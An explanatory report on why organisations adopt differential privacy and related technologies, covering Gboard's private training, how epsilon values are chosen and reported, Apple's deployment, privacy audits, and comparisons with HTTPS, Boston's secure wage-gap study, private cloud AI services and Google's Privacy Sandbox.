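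Google released VaultGemma mainly to encourage research, so it isn't evidence that companies find this trade worthwhile. A company that wanted a chatbot would have little reason to choose it over Gemma 3 unless the privacy of the training data mattered a great deal. Gboard avoids much of the problem by training small models for narrow tasks. It also trains them on public text first, so they learn basic grammar without using any of the privacy budget.

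### Free software and changed habits

Much of the code that Google used is free. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes a library with tools for clipping, adding noise, choosing batches and tracking privacy loss. Parts of the library went into VaultGemma. In a conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha, McKenna and colleagues (2026) recommend it to companies that want to adapt a language model to their own confidential data. Such libraries save a company from writing difficult code in which small mistakes matter. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues point out that many implementations of DP-SGD skip the random choice of batches that the privacy calculation assumes, so they may protect people less than claimed.

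For statistics, the most encouraging evidence comes from a usability study at the University of Vermont. According to Tumult Labs' *Evaluating the usability of differential privacy tools with data practitioners*, 83% of participants who used the company's software completed three tasks within an hour, although none had used it before. Everyone who finished got the privacy guarantee they intended, which is impressive because a privacy mistake doesn't show in the output. But Tumult Labs was advertising its product and gave no figures for the competing tools. The set tasks also left out much of the work of a real deployment, such as agreeing on ε with colleagues.

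Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Look at the Data!*, got a less encouraging result with more open-ended work. They watched and interviewed 19 data practitioners who used DP Creator, a prototype for people without expertise in DP. The participants liked the idea of opening sensitive data to more people, but DP caused difficulties at every stage of their work, and they thought they would still need training and expert help. Some of the researchers had helped design DP Creator, which makes the criticism more credible.

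Analysts using differential privacy (DP) have to make decisions about data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose an analyst wants the average income of 1,000 people at ε = 1. The noise has to be large enough to hide the highest possible income, so the analyst must first set a cap. With a cap of €200,000, the noise gives the average a standard error of about €283. With a cap of €10 million, the error is about €14,000, and the result is useless. If the cap is too low, the software reduces incomes above it to the cap, and the average comes out too small. Analysts would normally look up the highest income in the data, but under DP that would itself leak information, so they have to rely on outside knowledge.

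Better software can suggest a cap or explain the choice, but it has no information about what the analyst needs the average for. It also can't restore analysts' ability to browse through records, which the companies without DP were reluctant to give up. Cummings and colleagues regard exploring data under DP as a largely unsolved problem.

### The inventors on the payroll

The people behind Gboard's models invented many of the methods they used. Brendan McMahan co-wrote the DP-SGD paper, the announcement of the first Gboard model with a guarantee, the paper on BLT-DP-FTRL and the 2026 talk on JAX-Privacy. Ilya Mironov and Kunal Talwar, who also co-wrote the DP-SGD paper, had worked with the inventors of DP. Mironov co-wrote the 2006 paper with Dwork, McSherry and others that introduced δ, and Talwar developed another of the field's basic methods with McSherry in 2007.

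This expertise mattered most when the standard method failed. DP-SGD's guarantee didn't work on phones, and Google had people who could devise and analyse an alternative. A company that could only download a library would probably have had to give up or release its models without a guarantee. Getting the alternative into a product also took many other people. McMahan and Thakurta credit 24 colleagues on four teams for a model with 1.3 million parameters, and *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes the wider project as a multi-year effort.

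But having the inventors on staff doesn't guarantee wide use. Dwork and McSherry were working at Microsoft when they helped invent DP, yet Microsoft has far fewer projects than Google on Desfontaines's list. Google's experts also couldn't overcome the noise in RAPPOR. An organization can also get expertise from outside, as the Wikimedia Foundation did from Tumult Labs. Cause and effect are hard to separate too, because a company that already plans to use DP has a good reason to hire the leading experts in it.

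Some expertise seems to have been necessary, at least for new kinds of deployment. Repeating a deployment is easier. Xu and colleagues found that the same learning rate and clipping limit worked for many of Gboard's languages, so later models needed little or no tuning. The first Spanish model must have taken far more work than the twentieth model.

### Could other organisations have afforded it?

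Gboard is good evidence that cost can hold adoption back. Google wanted a formal guarantee but couldn't get one with the algorithm it deployed in 2020. Within a few years of finding an algorithm that could provide one, it extended DP to all its keyboard models, though no new law required it to. But Google already wanted DP and had the staff and data to use it.

Elsewhere, free libraries and lower computing overhead have had less effect. The libraries have been available for years, yet few organisations are known to have adopted DP. Computing was probably never the main obstacle for organisations that publish statistics, because adding noise to a table takes almost no computing. For them, the larger burdens are experts' time and lost accuracy.

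A medium-sized company with plenty of data could pay for experts' time, for instance by hiring a consultant. Most such companies could have afforded differential privacy if they had wanted it enough, as the Wikimedia Foundation did.

Spending more money does much less to recover lost accuracy. An agency that needs to know whether a village had 12 cases of flu or 15 can't get a reliable answer at ε = 1, however many experts it hires. It can combine data from several villages or years, accept a larger ε, or do without DP.

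## How do you know that a privacy guarantee is strong enough?

Engineers who use differential privacy (DP) can calculate how much protection a change to their system adds or removes, which few other ways of protecting statistics allow. But an outsider can't tell from the resulting number, ε, whether the protection is adequate. Companies calculate ε for different amounts of data, such as one typed emoji or a month of someone's data. Experts disagree about how high it can safely be, and some adopters don't publish it.

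### What ε promises

Swapping records or deleting names may stop the attacks a statistician anticipated but fail against others. DP limits all attacks because its guarantee doesn't depend on who the attacker is, as *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains. An attacker with a faster computer or a leaked customer list still can't exceed the limit. An agency can also add up the limits for all the tables it publishes, which nobody can do for tables with swapped records.

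Suppose a snooper thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a neighbour has a rare disease. The table shows the most that the neighbour's own record could raise that estimate.

| ε | Largest possible rise in the odds (e^ε) | Snooper's highest possible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.73% |
| 4 | 55 times | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 75% |
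| 20 | 485 million times | 99.9998% |

At ε = 1, an attacker still knows almost nothing. At ε = 8, a wild guess could become a confident one, and at ε = 20, close to the 2020 census's total of 19.61, it could become a near certainty. A company can truthfully advertise differential privacy at any of these settings.

But these figures are upper limits on an attacker's success, and real attacks may do much worse. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, considers an attacker who tries to tell whether a person's data are in a dataset. If we know only that ε = 2, we have to allow for an attacker who is wrong 12% of the time about people who are in the dataset and 12% of the time about people who aren't. For the Gaussian mechanism, which adds bell-curve noise and underlies most private training, a full analysis puts both error rates at about 40%,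 close to the 50% expected from guessing. The gap is wider at ε = 8. If we know only that value, we have to allow for an attacker who is wrong once in 3,000 guesses, while the best attack on one DP-SGD setup is wrong about one time in five. A large ε therefore means that nobody has proved the protection strong, though it may still be good.

Comparing two values of ε can also mislead, because each comes with a δ, the small probability of exceeding the limit. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 6 and δ = 0.00001 is less private than one with ε = 8 and δ = 0.000000001. Google Research complained in *Making ML models differentially private* (2023) that loose reporting makes it hard to choose the best method.

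Kulynych and colleagues want researchers to report a different number, μ, where it fits. If a system has μ = 1.57, telling whether someone is in the data is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a single number came from, when the curves' centres are 1.57 standard deviations apart. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025) finds that μ works very well in three cases, including the US census. It doesn't fit some methods, such as randomised response.

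### What researchers found in Apple's software

Apple announced in 2016 that it used DP, but didn't give any ε. In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the settings from the software itself. They read the configuration files on a Mac, disassembled the program, changed its settings and watched how the reports meant for Apple changed. Aleksandra Korolova had earlier helped design Google's RAPPOR, a similar system.

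Each item had an ε of 1 or 2, in line with the research literature. But a device could send several items a day: one emoji and one search item at ε = 1, two new words at ε = 2, and ten links into apps at ε = 1, for a total of 16. The allowance renewed every day and any unused part carried over, so the total could reach 5,840 after a year, which is so high that the formal limit rules out nothing. Macs didn't yet send the links, so their total was 6 a day, and iPhones with slightly older settings were at 14. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the daily allowance had risen by at least 29. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for using DP at all, but warned that the company could weaken the guarantee in this way without anyone knowing.

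According to Wired, Apple replied that people had to opt in to the collection, and it disputed many of the findings, including how far it could link data to a particular user. Linking matters because adding up a year of reports only makes sense if someone can tell that they came from the same person. Apple said it sent no user identifiers with the reports, and Tang and colleagues left the effect of this for later research. But if the protection depends on Apple discarding the links between reports, its customers have to trust Apple, and local DP is supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

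Access Now gave Apple credit for drawing all health data, for instance, from a single allowance, because one health measurement often reveals something about another. But the group objected to the renewals. Brogan's *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* reports that researchers at Imperial College London later showed that someone could infer a person's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data protected by Apple's method.

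Later in 2017, Apple published settings of ε = 4 for an emoji and ε = 8 for a new word. These were higher than the ones Tang and colleagues had found, perhaps because Apple had since changed its methods.

Outsiders could check Apple's claims only because the software runs on the customer's device. Independent researchers can't reverse-engineer a central system that runs on a company's servers.

### One system, several values of ε

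Khavkin and Toch compared the ε of the deployments they found with the values in 81 academic papers. The median was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for the papers. Taken at face value, these medians allow a snooper's odds to rise by a factor of up to 15 for companies, 330 for governments and non-profits, and 1.1 for the papers.

Companies probably don't protect people better than public bodies do. Khavkin and Toch converted repeated data collection to a daily ε where they could, but left one-off releases unchanged. Someone who contributes every day to a system with a daily ε of 2.7 will have a total ε above the public bodies' 5.8 by the third day. The gap between research and practice is more convincing, although part of it exists because companies use local DP more than academics do, and local DP needs a larger ε to produce useful results.

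A single system can have several values of ε. RAPPOR's designers gave it 0.53 for one report and 2.04 for everything a browser ever reveals about an unchanged homepage. According to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*, Google claimed 2 in most cases and a lifetime ceiling of 8 to 9. Khavkin and Toch list 25.63 a day, roughly the total for 48 half-hourly reports if we ignore the stored answer that limits that total. For Apple's data on videos that play automatically, they list 8 per event, while Desfontaines's list on *Ted is writing things* gives 16 per day. LinkedIn's query system has an ε of 0.15 for one query and 34.9 for a month of queries by one analyst. Each figure can be defended, but a company that quotes only its smallest ε will look much safer than one that quotes its largest.

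Kareem Amin, Alex Kulesza and Sergei Vassilvitskii, all at Google, argue in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* that calculating ε requires the same messy judgements about privacy that DP was meant to replace. One such judgement is what to count as a person. Many websites identify visitors only by cookies, so a system may protect each cookie separately. Someone who opens a new private window for every visit to an embarrassing website is then counted as many people, so the most careful visitors get the least protection. The website could avoid this by tracking which cookies belong to the same person, but it would then have to store identifiers that it could otherwise have deleted.

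They also doubt that organisations can keep a meaningful running total of ε. An analyst exploring a dataset normally might use up an ε of 50 or more in a single session. Any large system will also eventually publish some exact figure, such as the size of a file to the nearest terabyte, and strictly speaking, one such figure makes ε infinite. An organisation that leaves the figure out of the total because it is obviously harmless is again relying on human judgement.

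When the total ε is high, you also can't use it to tell good systems from bad ones. A system that answers 1,000 questions at ε = 0.05 each has a total of 50 and might be acceptable. A system that publishes everyone's answer to a sensitive yes-or-no question, with less than a one in a billion trillion chance of getting any given answer wrong, has the same total and is obviously unacceptable.

Most of these objections apply at least as strongly to the alternatives. A company that deletes names or groups its figures also decides whose data to protect and how often to publish, and it may never write those decisions down. DP forces the company to make them explicitly. Still, Amin and colleagues are right that someone who sees only the final number can't tell what the company decided.

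### Publishing the settings

In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan called on companies to disclose their differential privacy settings in *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!* They interviewed practitioners and proposed a public registry (OpenDP, *References and resources*). They hoped that shared knowledge would lead to "judicious" use of differential privacy (quoted in Howarth 2026, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*).

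The prototype registry that Nanayakkara and colleagues built has a card for each of its 21 deployments. The card gives ε and the privacy unit, which is the person, device or event that the guarantee covers. It also has space for how privacy losses add up over time, whom people have to trust, and which figures the organisation publishes without noise. These details would clear up much of the confusion over RAPPOR and LinkedIn. But the design has three levels of openness, and the lowest requires only basic facts such as the project's name and purpose, so an organisation could register without disclosing ε.

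Sixteen practitioners tried the prototype. They learned new details about past deployments and asked new questions about them, though this didn't always change their overall view of DP. When the researchers asked them to plan a deployment, the practitioners based their choices on similar projects in the registry, but they differed on what made a project similar.

If organisations copy each other's privacy settings, future guarantees could become stronger or weaker. In a conference abstract, Howarth suggests that comparing themselves with others may motivate organisations to protect people better. However, Israel's Ministry of Health has already used past releases as a benchmark, and aimed for an ε below 10 as a result. If early adopters chose loose settings, a registry of deployments could make those settings look normal. Under the registry's proposed rules, an editorial board would check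 that entries are complete but would not judge the quality of the deployments.

OpenDP and its partners announced the live registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and NIST has proposed hosting it. Under Howarth's timetable, NIST would launch its version around August 2026, subject to a decision that Harvard SEAS describes as pending.

NIST had already addressed a related problem in its guidelines on DP, finished in March 2025. In NIST's example, a software vendor promises that its product makes it impossible to identify anyone in a database. DP can't do that at any useful ε, because it limits probabilities without bringing them to zero. The guidelines, by Near and colleagues, advise customers to consider much more than ε. They arrange the things to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common "privacy hazards" that arise when an organisation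 puts the mathematics into practice.

### Testing the code

A published ε is only correct if the software does what the proof assumes. Mironov showed in 2012 that ordinary rounding in computer arithmetic could let an attacker recover information that Laplace noise was meant to hide. More recently, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things* reported that a new approach to privacy auditing had uncovered several bugs in differential privacy libraries.

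An auditor tests a system by attacking it. For example, the auditor might train a model 2,000 times, adding a planted record in half of the runs, and then guess from each finished model whether the record was there. Suppose the auditor says "yes" for 60% of the models that had the record and for 3% of those that didn't. If δ is negligible, DP allows the first rate to be at most e^ε times the second, so

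ε ≥ ln(0.60 / 0.03) = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

A developer who claimed ε = 1 for this model must have made a mistake, since luck can hardly explain such a large difference over 2,000 runs. If the attack had failed, the auditor would have learned much less, because a stronger attack might have succeeded. An audit therefore puts a minimum on the true ε, rather than the maximum that a proof gives.

Organisations that use a large ε often cite attacks that failed as evidence that their data are safe in practice, as the Census Bureau did. Amin and colleagues ask what value the mathematical guarantee then has. At ε = 2 it still has some, because it limits the damage from an attack the testers missed. At ε = 50 the safety of the data depends entirely on the tests, as it would if the organisation had swapped records instead.

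### Engineers, regulators and buyers

A measure can help engineers choose between designs, regulators verify a company's claims, or buyers compare products, but it can be good for one of these purposes and nearly useless for another.

ε has been most useful to engineers. Google tested its system for publishing popular searches at ε = 6, then cut this to 2 for each search in production and dropped searches that fewer than 50 people had made. Microsoft's researchers mainly used ε = 3 when they tested a system for suggesting replies to emails, but the company deployed it at 4, the most its policy allows. Khavkin and Toch call this a 33% weaker guarantee, which understates the change. Since ε is an exponent, the limit on a snooper's odds rose by a factor of 2.7. Either way, the engineers could calculate what they were giving up.

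Organisations have had little help in deciding how strong a privacy guarantee needs to be. Vassilvitskii, Chien and Thakurta, who co-wrote the guide *How to DP-fy ML*, say the lack of practical advice on this is one obstacle to adoption. Guarantees are measured by ε, and a lower value means stronger privacy. Academics often recommend an ε of at most 1, while Kulynych describes a convention in machine learning that anything below 10 is generally acceptable. An ε of 1 allows an attacker's odds that a particular person's data was used to rise by a factor of up to 2.7, and an ε of 10 allows a factor of up to 22,000. Khavkin and Toch reviewed how guarantees were chosen in 32 commercial deployments. Nine organisations weighed privacy against accuracy, five started from a fixed requirement (in one case an error of 1%), six followed common practice, four cited policy, law or ethics, and eight gave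 no reason.

Regulators have made little use of ε. They can read a proof, but to verify a company's claim they would also need its code and, for central DP, access to its servers. They would then need a maximum ε to compare the result with, and the UK's privacy regulator, for example, hasn't set one. The US Commerce Department's ban on noise applies regardless of ε. Dwork (2026) objects in *An American privacy emergency* that the ban takes official statistics back to the methods of the early 1970s.

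Buyers have benefited least. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to let people adjust how fast they lose privacy, but Khavkin and Toch found no deployment that takes account of users' preferences. Khavkin and Toch suggest privacy labels modelled on nutrition labels. These labels would have to use the same privacy unit, period and δ for every product. Otherwise, a careful shopper could choose ε = 6 over ε = 8 and still get the product with weaker privacy.

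Measurability doesn't seem to be the main reason organisations choose a privacy method. Aggregation and the deletion of names remain much more common than DP, even though they have no number comparable to DP's, and the nine companies without DP couldn't measure the privacy they already had.

Being able to measure a guarantee's strength seems to have mattered more inside organisations that already wanted DP. Without ε, Google's keyboard team would have had no clear way to tell that the method it deployed in 2020 fell short, or how much its later methods improved on it.

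## Do other privacy technologies bear out the same factors?

Chrome now loads almost every web page over an encrypted connection, while the kind of encrypted calculation behind Boston's wage-gap study remains rare after a decade. Whether someone who controls default settings, such as a browser maker, wants the technique explains this difference better than law or measurability does. That support isn't always enough, since Google's Privacy Sandbox had it and still failed. Whether a technique lets an organisation do something new also helps explain why some projects started.

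### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody on the network can read or alter the page. It protects data in transit, so it is not a privacy-enhancing technology in the narrow sense, but researchers have measured its adoption unusually well. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chrome used HTTPS for about 30–45% of page visits in 2015 and 95–99% by around 2020.

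Price and installation time were obvious obstacles at first. A website needs a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for the site's identity. In 2015, the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for one domain, and administrators often needed over an hour to install the certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the whole process. By January 2019, it had issued 538 million certificates.

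Aas, Barnes and colleagues argue in *Let's Encrypt* that the certificate authority they founded had to be both free and automatic. A small non-profit could afford to issue free certificates only by automating the work, and a hosting company could hardly automate millions of certificates if it had to pay for each one. They also stress compatibility. An older authority vouched for Let's Encrypt, so nearly every browser accepted its certificates immediately. A rival scheme called DANE, published in 2012, required browsers to change first, and neither browser makers nor websites had a reason to adopt it before the other did.

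Free certificates can't account for most of the growth in HTTPS page visits, however, because people spend much of their time on large sites that bought certificates elsewhere. Let's Encrypt protected only 3.6% of the connections that users of Firefox's test version made, though it mattered much more to small sites. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues) attributes the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace, and the growth among top sites to public demand and new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

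Small sites' use of HTTPS also varied greatly between hosting companies. In *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018) scanned a million sites in August 2017. Outside the 10,000 most popular, 80.6% of sites on Cloudflare supported HTTPS, compared with 25.4% of sites that ran their own servers and 23.8% of those on GoDaddy. Cloudflare switched HTTPS on automatically at no charge, while GoDaddy charged extra for it or left it out of its cheapest plan. Sites whose server software worked with Let's Encrypt's simple installer were no more likely to use HTTPS than other sites.

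This suggests that making a decision easier increases adoption less than making it for the customer. The evidence is only a correlation, since people may choose Cloudflare because they care about security. Many site owners also got certificates on their own. The largest hosts that automatically gave every customer a certificate accounted for only 34% of the names that Let's Encrypt protected.

Browser makers and search engines put pressure on websites in several ways:

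- In August 2014, Google began to favour HTTPS sites in its search results. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) describes this as a "very lightweight signal" that affected fewer than 1% of searches.
- Browsers restricted some new features to HTTPS, including the one that lets a website work offline.
- In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. Chrome labelled all such pages "Not secure" from July 2018.

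The warnings came too late to explain the early growth. Between February 2016 and February 2017, the share of 100 top non-Google websites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. Google had announced the first warnings in September 2016, so some sites may have acted in anticipation. Law seems to have played a small part, since a White House memorandum required HTTPS on US federal websites but commercial sites adopted it without a similar order.

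Unlike differential privacy, HTTPS was also easy to check, because a browser can instantly detect whether a connection is encrypted. Measuring the encrypted share of web browsing is harder. In an example from Felt and colleagues, two people search on Google and visit the same nine unencrypted sites. One opens each site in a new tab, so 10% of the page loads are encrypted. The other returns to Google in the same window between sites, so 50% are encrypted. This ambiguity did little harm, because a site owner only needed to know whether a particular site used HTTPS.

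After 2020, adoption levelled off. Thompson and colleagues contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and found that for many of them the change wasn't especially hard, but "simply has not received attention". Chrome therefore changed its default in October 2026, and now asks users for permission before opening an unencrypted connection to a public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton et al., 2026) explains that people often missed the old label, and that it appeared only after the connection had exposed their data.

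Google could make this change because most sites had already moved to encrypted connections. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. In 2015, when more than half of page visits were unencrypted, similar warnings would have interrupted people constantly, and many would probably have switched to another browser. So Google had to wait for cheaper certificates and voluntary adoption before it could set a strict default, even though it made the most popular browser.

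### Boston's wage-gap study

In 2013, Boston's leaders wanted to measure the city's pay gaps from employers' payrolls, which are more detailed than census data. Local businesses pledged to contribute figures to the Boston Women's Workforce Council, but the project stalled. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) explains that the businesses feared legal and commercial trouble if their data got out, and that the organisations that might have held the data feared lawsuits too.

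Boston University then proposed secure multiparty computation, in which nobody has to hold the data. Suppose three companies have payrolls of $40 million, $70 million and $90 million. Each adds a large random number to its payroll, say 512, 208 and 931 million. The companies send the disguised payrolls (552, 278 and 1,021) to the university and the random numbers to a third party. The third party adds up the random numbers and tells the university only their sum, 1,651. The university subtracts this from the sum of the disguised payrolls, 1,851, and gets the combined payroll of $200 million without learning any company's payroll. The real system does this for each group of employees, such as women or Black workers.

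A pilot in June 2015 revived the project, and by March 2016 the council had 110 employers, according to Boston University's *Calculating Gender Pay Equity*. The first report covered 112,600 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to Brown's *Tackling the Wage Gap with Code*. Boston University's *Addressing the Gender & Racial Wage Gaps with Data Science* reports that a later round covered 156,000 employees, or 14% of the area's workforce. The study was still running in 2025, when it found a gap of 12 cents. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) describes this as a fall of nearly half in two years.

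This is better evidence than most adoption stories because we can compare the same project before and after. The employers had already made their pledge and faced much the same legal risks throughout, yet they shared their data only once the new method was available. The council's director, quoted in Boston University's *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023), also credited the secure platform for employers' willingness to take part. Employers also benefited from a private ranking of their pay gaps against those of other participants.

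But besides changing the mathematics, the university spent two years on the project, much of it explaining the method to employers and building a system around web browsers and Excel spreadsheets. Himmelsbach and colleagues report that this time cost more than the computing. The university also chose a protocol that was easy to explain over one with stronger protection. If the two parties that receive the numbers broke the rules and pooled what they had, they could recover each company's payroll. Employers accepted this, partly because cheating would have damaged both parties' reputations and exposed them to legal liability.

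A later Massachusetts law, which the governor signed in 2024, requires employers with 100 or more staff to submit wage data, and the state chose Boston University to build the platform, as the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close* reports. The law does not require cryptography, but it may bring the technique to many employers who would never have volunteered to use it.

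Apart from this expansion, the method has spread slowly. The university adapted it for a study of business spending with minority-owned firms and for Callisto, a service for survivors of sexual violence. But Himmelsbach and colleagues found few full deployments of secure multiparty computation in 2024. They say adapting a protocol to new uses remains hard, as it is with differential privacy.

### Measuring whether advertisements work

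Advertising companies had a similar problem and more money to spend on it. Suppose Google knows which 100,000 people saw a shop's advertisement, and the shop knows what each of its 20,000 customers spent. Both want to know how much those 100,000 people spent at the shop, but neither wants to give the other its list.

*On Deploying Secure Computing Commercially* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google prepared a solution for routine use. In the basic version, Google and the shop each scramble their customers' identifiers with a secret key, then swap lists and scramble each other's. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a person on both lists has the same doubly scrambled string on each. Neither company can recover the name from that string. The shop also encrypts its sales figures so that Google can add them up without reading them. The two companies learn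 only that, for example, 1,200 people were on both lists and spent $54,000 in total. A later version of the paper, *On Deploying Secure Computing*, calls the deployment successful.

Advertisers also want to know whether people who bought something after seeing an advertisement would have bought it anyway. *Privacy-Preserving Randomized Controlled Trials* (2021) describes a system that compares the purchases of people who were randomly shown an advertisement with those of people who weren't, and applies differential privacy to the result. The paper presents a design and an implementation but doesn't report regular use. Google has also begun to offer trusted hardware for advertising data to businesses of all sizes for free. A company that sells advertisements can easily justify the expense, because customers who can see that their advertisements work have a reason to buy more.

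Projects that work through a platform can also avoid the years of persuasion that Boston needed. In 2020, Apple and Google wanted health authorities to know how well their phones' COVID-19 exposure alerts were working. They joined with the non-profit that runs Let's Encrypt and several others to compute the statistics securely (Geoghegan, 2022, *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics*). Apple and Google could build the technique into software that people already had on their phones, whereas Boston University had to persuade one employer after another.

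### Private cloud services for AI

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 and began using it that October. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, such as rewriting a long document. Ordinary cloud services can encrypt a request on its way to the server, but the server has to decrypt it to answer, so the company's staff could in principle read it. That risk would have been awkward for Apple, which had told customers for years that their data stayed on their devices.

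Apple built servers around its own chips and removed the tools that administrators normally use to look inside a running machine. A request goes through these steps:

1. The phone asks several servers to prove which software they are running. Each answers with a signed fingerprint of its software.
2. The phone checks the fingerprints against a public log of approved versions, to which Apple can add entries but from which it can't quietly remove them.
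3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass the check can read it.
4. Another company relays the request and hides the phone's internet address, which makes it hard for an attacker to steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server.
5. A server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the data.

Outsiders can check much of this. Apple publishes the software its servers run, and researchers can start it on a Mac, inspect it and compare its fingerprint with the log. Apple has also published the source code of some components and offers up to $1 million for finding a serious flaw. But researchers can't open the servers in Apple's data centres, so they have to trust that Apple made the chips correctly and kept their secret keys safe. Apple says that it photographs and checks the hardware before use, and that an outside observer monitors the process.

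Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google followed in November with Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's case at launch relied more on an outside audit it had commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. The auditors found some flaws, including a timing leak that might help identify users in certain conditions. They concluded that Google had limited the risk to users' data well, unless Google as a whole organisation decided to break its own protections. That exception is important because a cautious customer may worry about exactly that risk.

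Trusted hardware in general is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a cloud company always has but an outside hacker rarely does.

No law required these services, they were expensive, and nobody has quantified how private they are. A fingerprint proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. But the companies had a strong commercial reason to build them, because they wanted to sell assistants that work with people's messages, calendars and recordings, and phones couldn't run the largest models. Each company also controlled the app or operating system that sends the requests, so customers didn't have to install or understand anything. Competition may have helped, since Meta and Google announced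 their services within 17 months of Apple's, but both probably already had related work under way.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Third-party cookies are small files that let an advertising company recognise the same browser on many websites. In August 2019, Google proposed a set of replacements called the Privacy Sandbox, and in January 2020 it said it planned to remove these cookies from Chrome within two years. One replacement, Topics, had the browser work out a person's main interests each week and share a few of them, such as "fitness", with advertisers. Another ran advertising auctions inside the browser. A third, Attribution Reporting, counted sales that followed an advertisement and could add noise to satisfy differential privacy.

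The companies and regulators involved wanted different things:

- Advertisers wanted to reach likely buyers and count the resulting sales. Cookies already let them do both.
- Publishers, such as newspapers, wanted high prices for their advertising space. Many have few readers who log in, so they know little about their audience without cookies.
- The UK's privacy regulator wanted less tracking. Its competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), feared that Google would gain from its rivals' loss of data, because Google would still know what people did on Search and YouTube.
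- Google wanted to answer criticism of tracking without damaging its advertising business, which sold space on other companies' websites as well as its own.

The CMA opened an investigation in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted legally binding promises from Google not to design the replacements to favour its own advertising business. Google also had to give the CMA at least 60 days' notice before removing the cookies, and an independent trustee monitored its conduct.

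Google made the main replacements for third-party cookies generally available in Chrome in 2023. In January 2024 it blocked the cookies for 1% of users so that companies could test advertising without them. In Google's tests, publishers that used its Ad Manager lost 34% of their automated advertising revenue without the cookies, and still lost 20% with the Privacy Sandbox on. Criteo, an advertising company that competes with Google, estimated that publishers would lose about 60% of their revenue from Chrome. Criteo had an interest in a bad result, but even a 20% loss would be hard for a newspaper to accept.

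In July 2024, after several delays, Google dropped the plan to remove the cookies and proposed asking users to choose instead. It abandoned that idea too in April 2025. In October 2025 the CMA released Google from its promises because the cookies were staying. That month Google also announced that it would retire most of the Privacy Sandbox, citing low adoption among other reasons. It kept a few narrower tools, including one that lets a chat window on a shopping site, for example, store information about a visitor without tracking them on other sites.

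Supervision by the competition regulator, the CMA, probably made it harder for Google to impose an unpopular change, without being the only reason it gave up. In April 2024, Google gave the CMA's need to review test results as one reason for a delay. But Google had first postponed the change in June 2021, before it was bound by any promises, and the revenue losses would have angered publishers under any regulator.

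Apple faced fewer of these conflicts and had little to lose, because it didn't run a large business placing advertisements on other companies' websites. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies by default in March 2020, even though advertisers had no complete set of replacements.

### Who sets the defaults, and who gains

The table compares the cases on the four suggested causes and the two additional factors.

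| Factor | HTTPS | Secure multiparty computation | Private cloud AI | Privacy Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Nearly universal | Regular use in a few places | Three large companies by late 2025 | Google withdrew most of it |
| Regulation | Minor: an order for US federal sites | Boston's wage law came nine years after the pilot | No direct requirement | Competition supervision slowed it |
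| Reputation | Public demand influenced top sites | Employers could show good faith | Strong, especially for Apple | Google wanted to answer criticism of tracking |
| Engineering cost | Fell sharply after 2015 | Two years' work for the first study | Very high | High for Google and advertising companies |
| Measurability | Easy to check for each connection | Employers relied mostly on trust | Software partly checkable, hardware much less so | Tests measured the lost revenue |
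| Control of defaults | Browser makers and hosts used it | None in Boston; strong for COVID-19 statistics | Complete | Google left the old cookies on |
| New business value | Some, from HTTPS-only features | Strong | Strong | Mostly negative for publishers |

Defaults seem to matter more than law or measurability for how widely a technique spreads. HTTPS and private cloud AI reached huge numbers of people who never chose them, and neither depended much on legislation. But a default works only if the company that controls it is willing to use it and others can't or won't stop it. Google put its new advertising tools into Chrome, yet advertising companies had little reason to rebuild their systems while the old cookies still worked.

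Measurability helped HTTPS but hurt the Privacy Sandbox, because the tests gave publishers a precise figure for their losses and there was no comparable figure for the gain in privacy. Organisations may therefore be less likely to adopt a technique after measuring it if the measurements cover its drawbacks better than its benefits.

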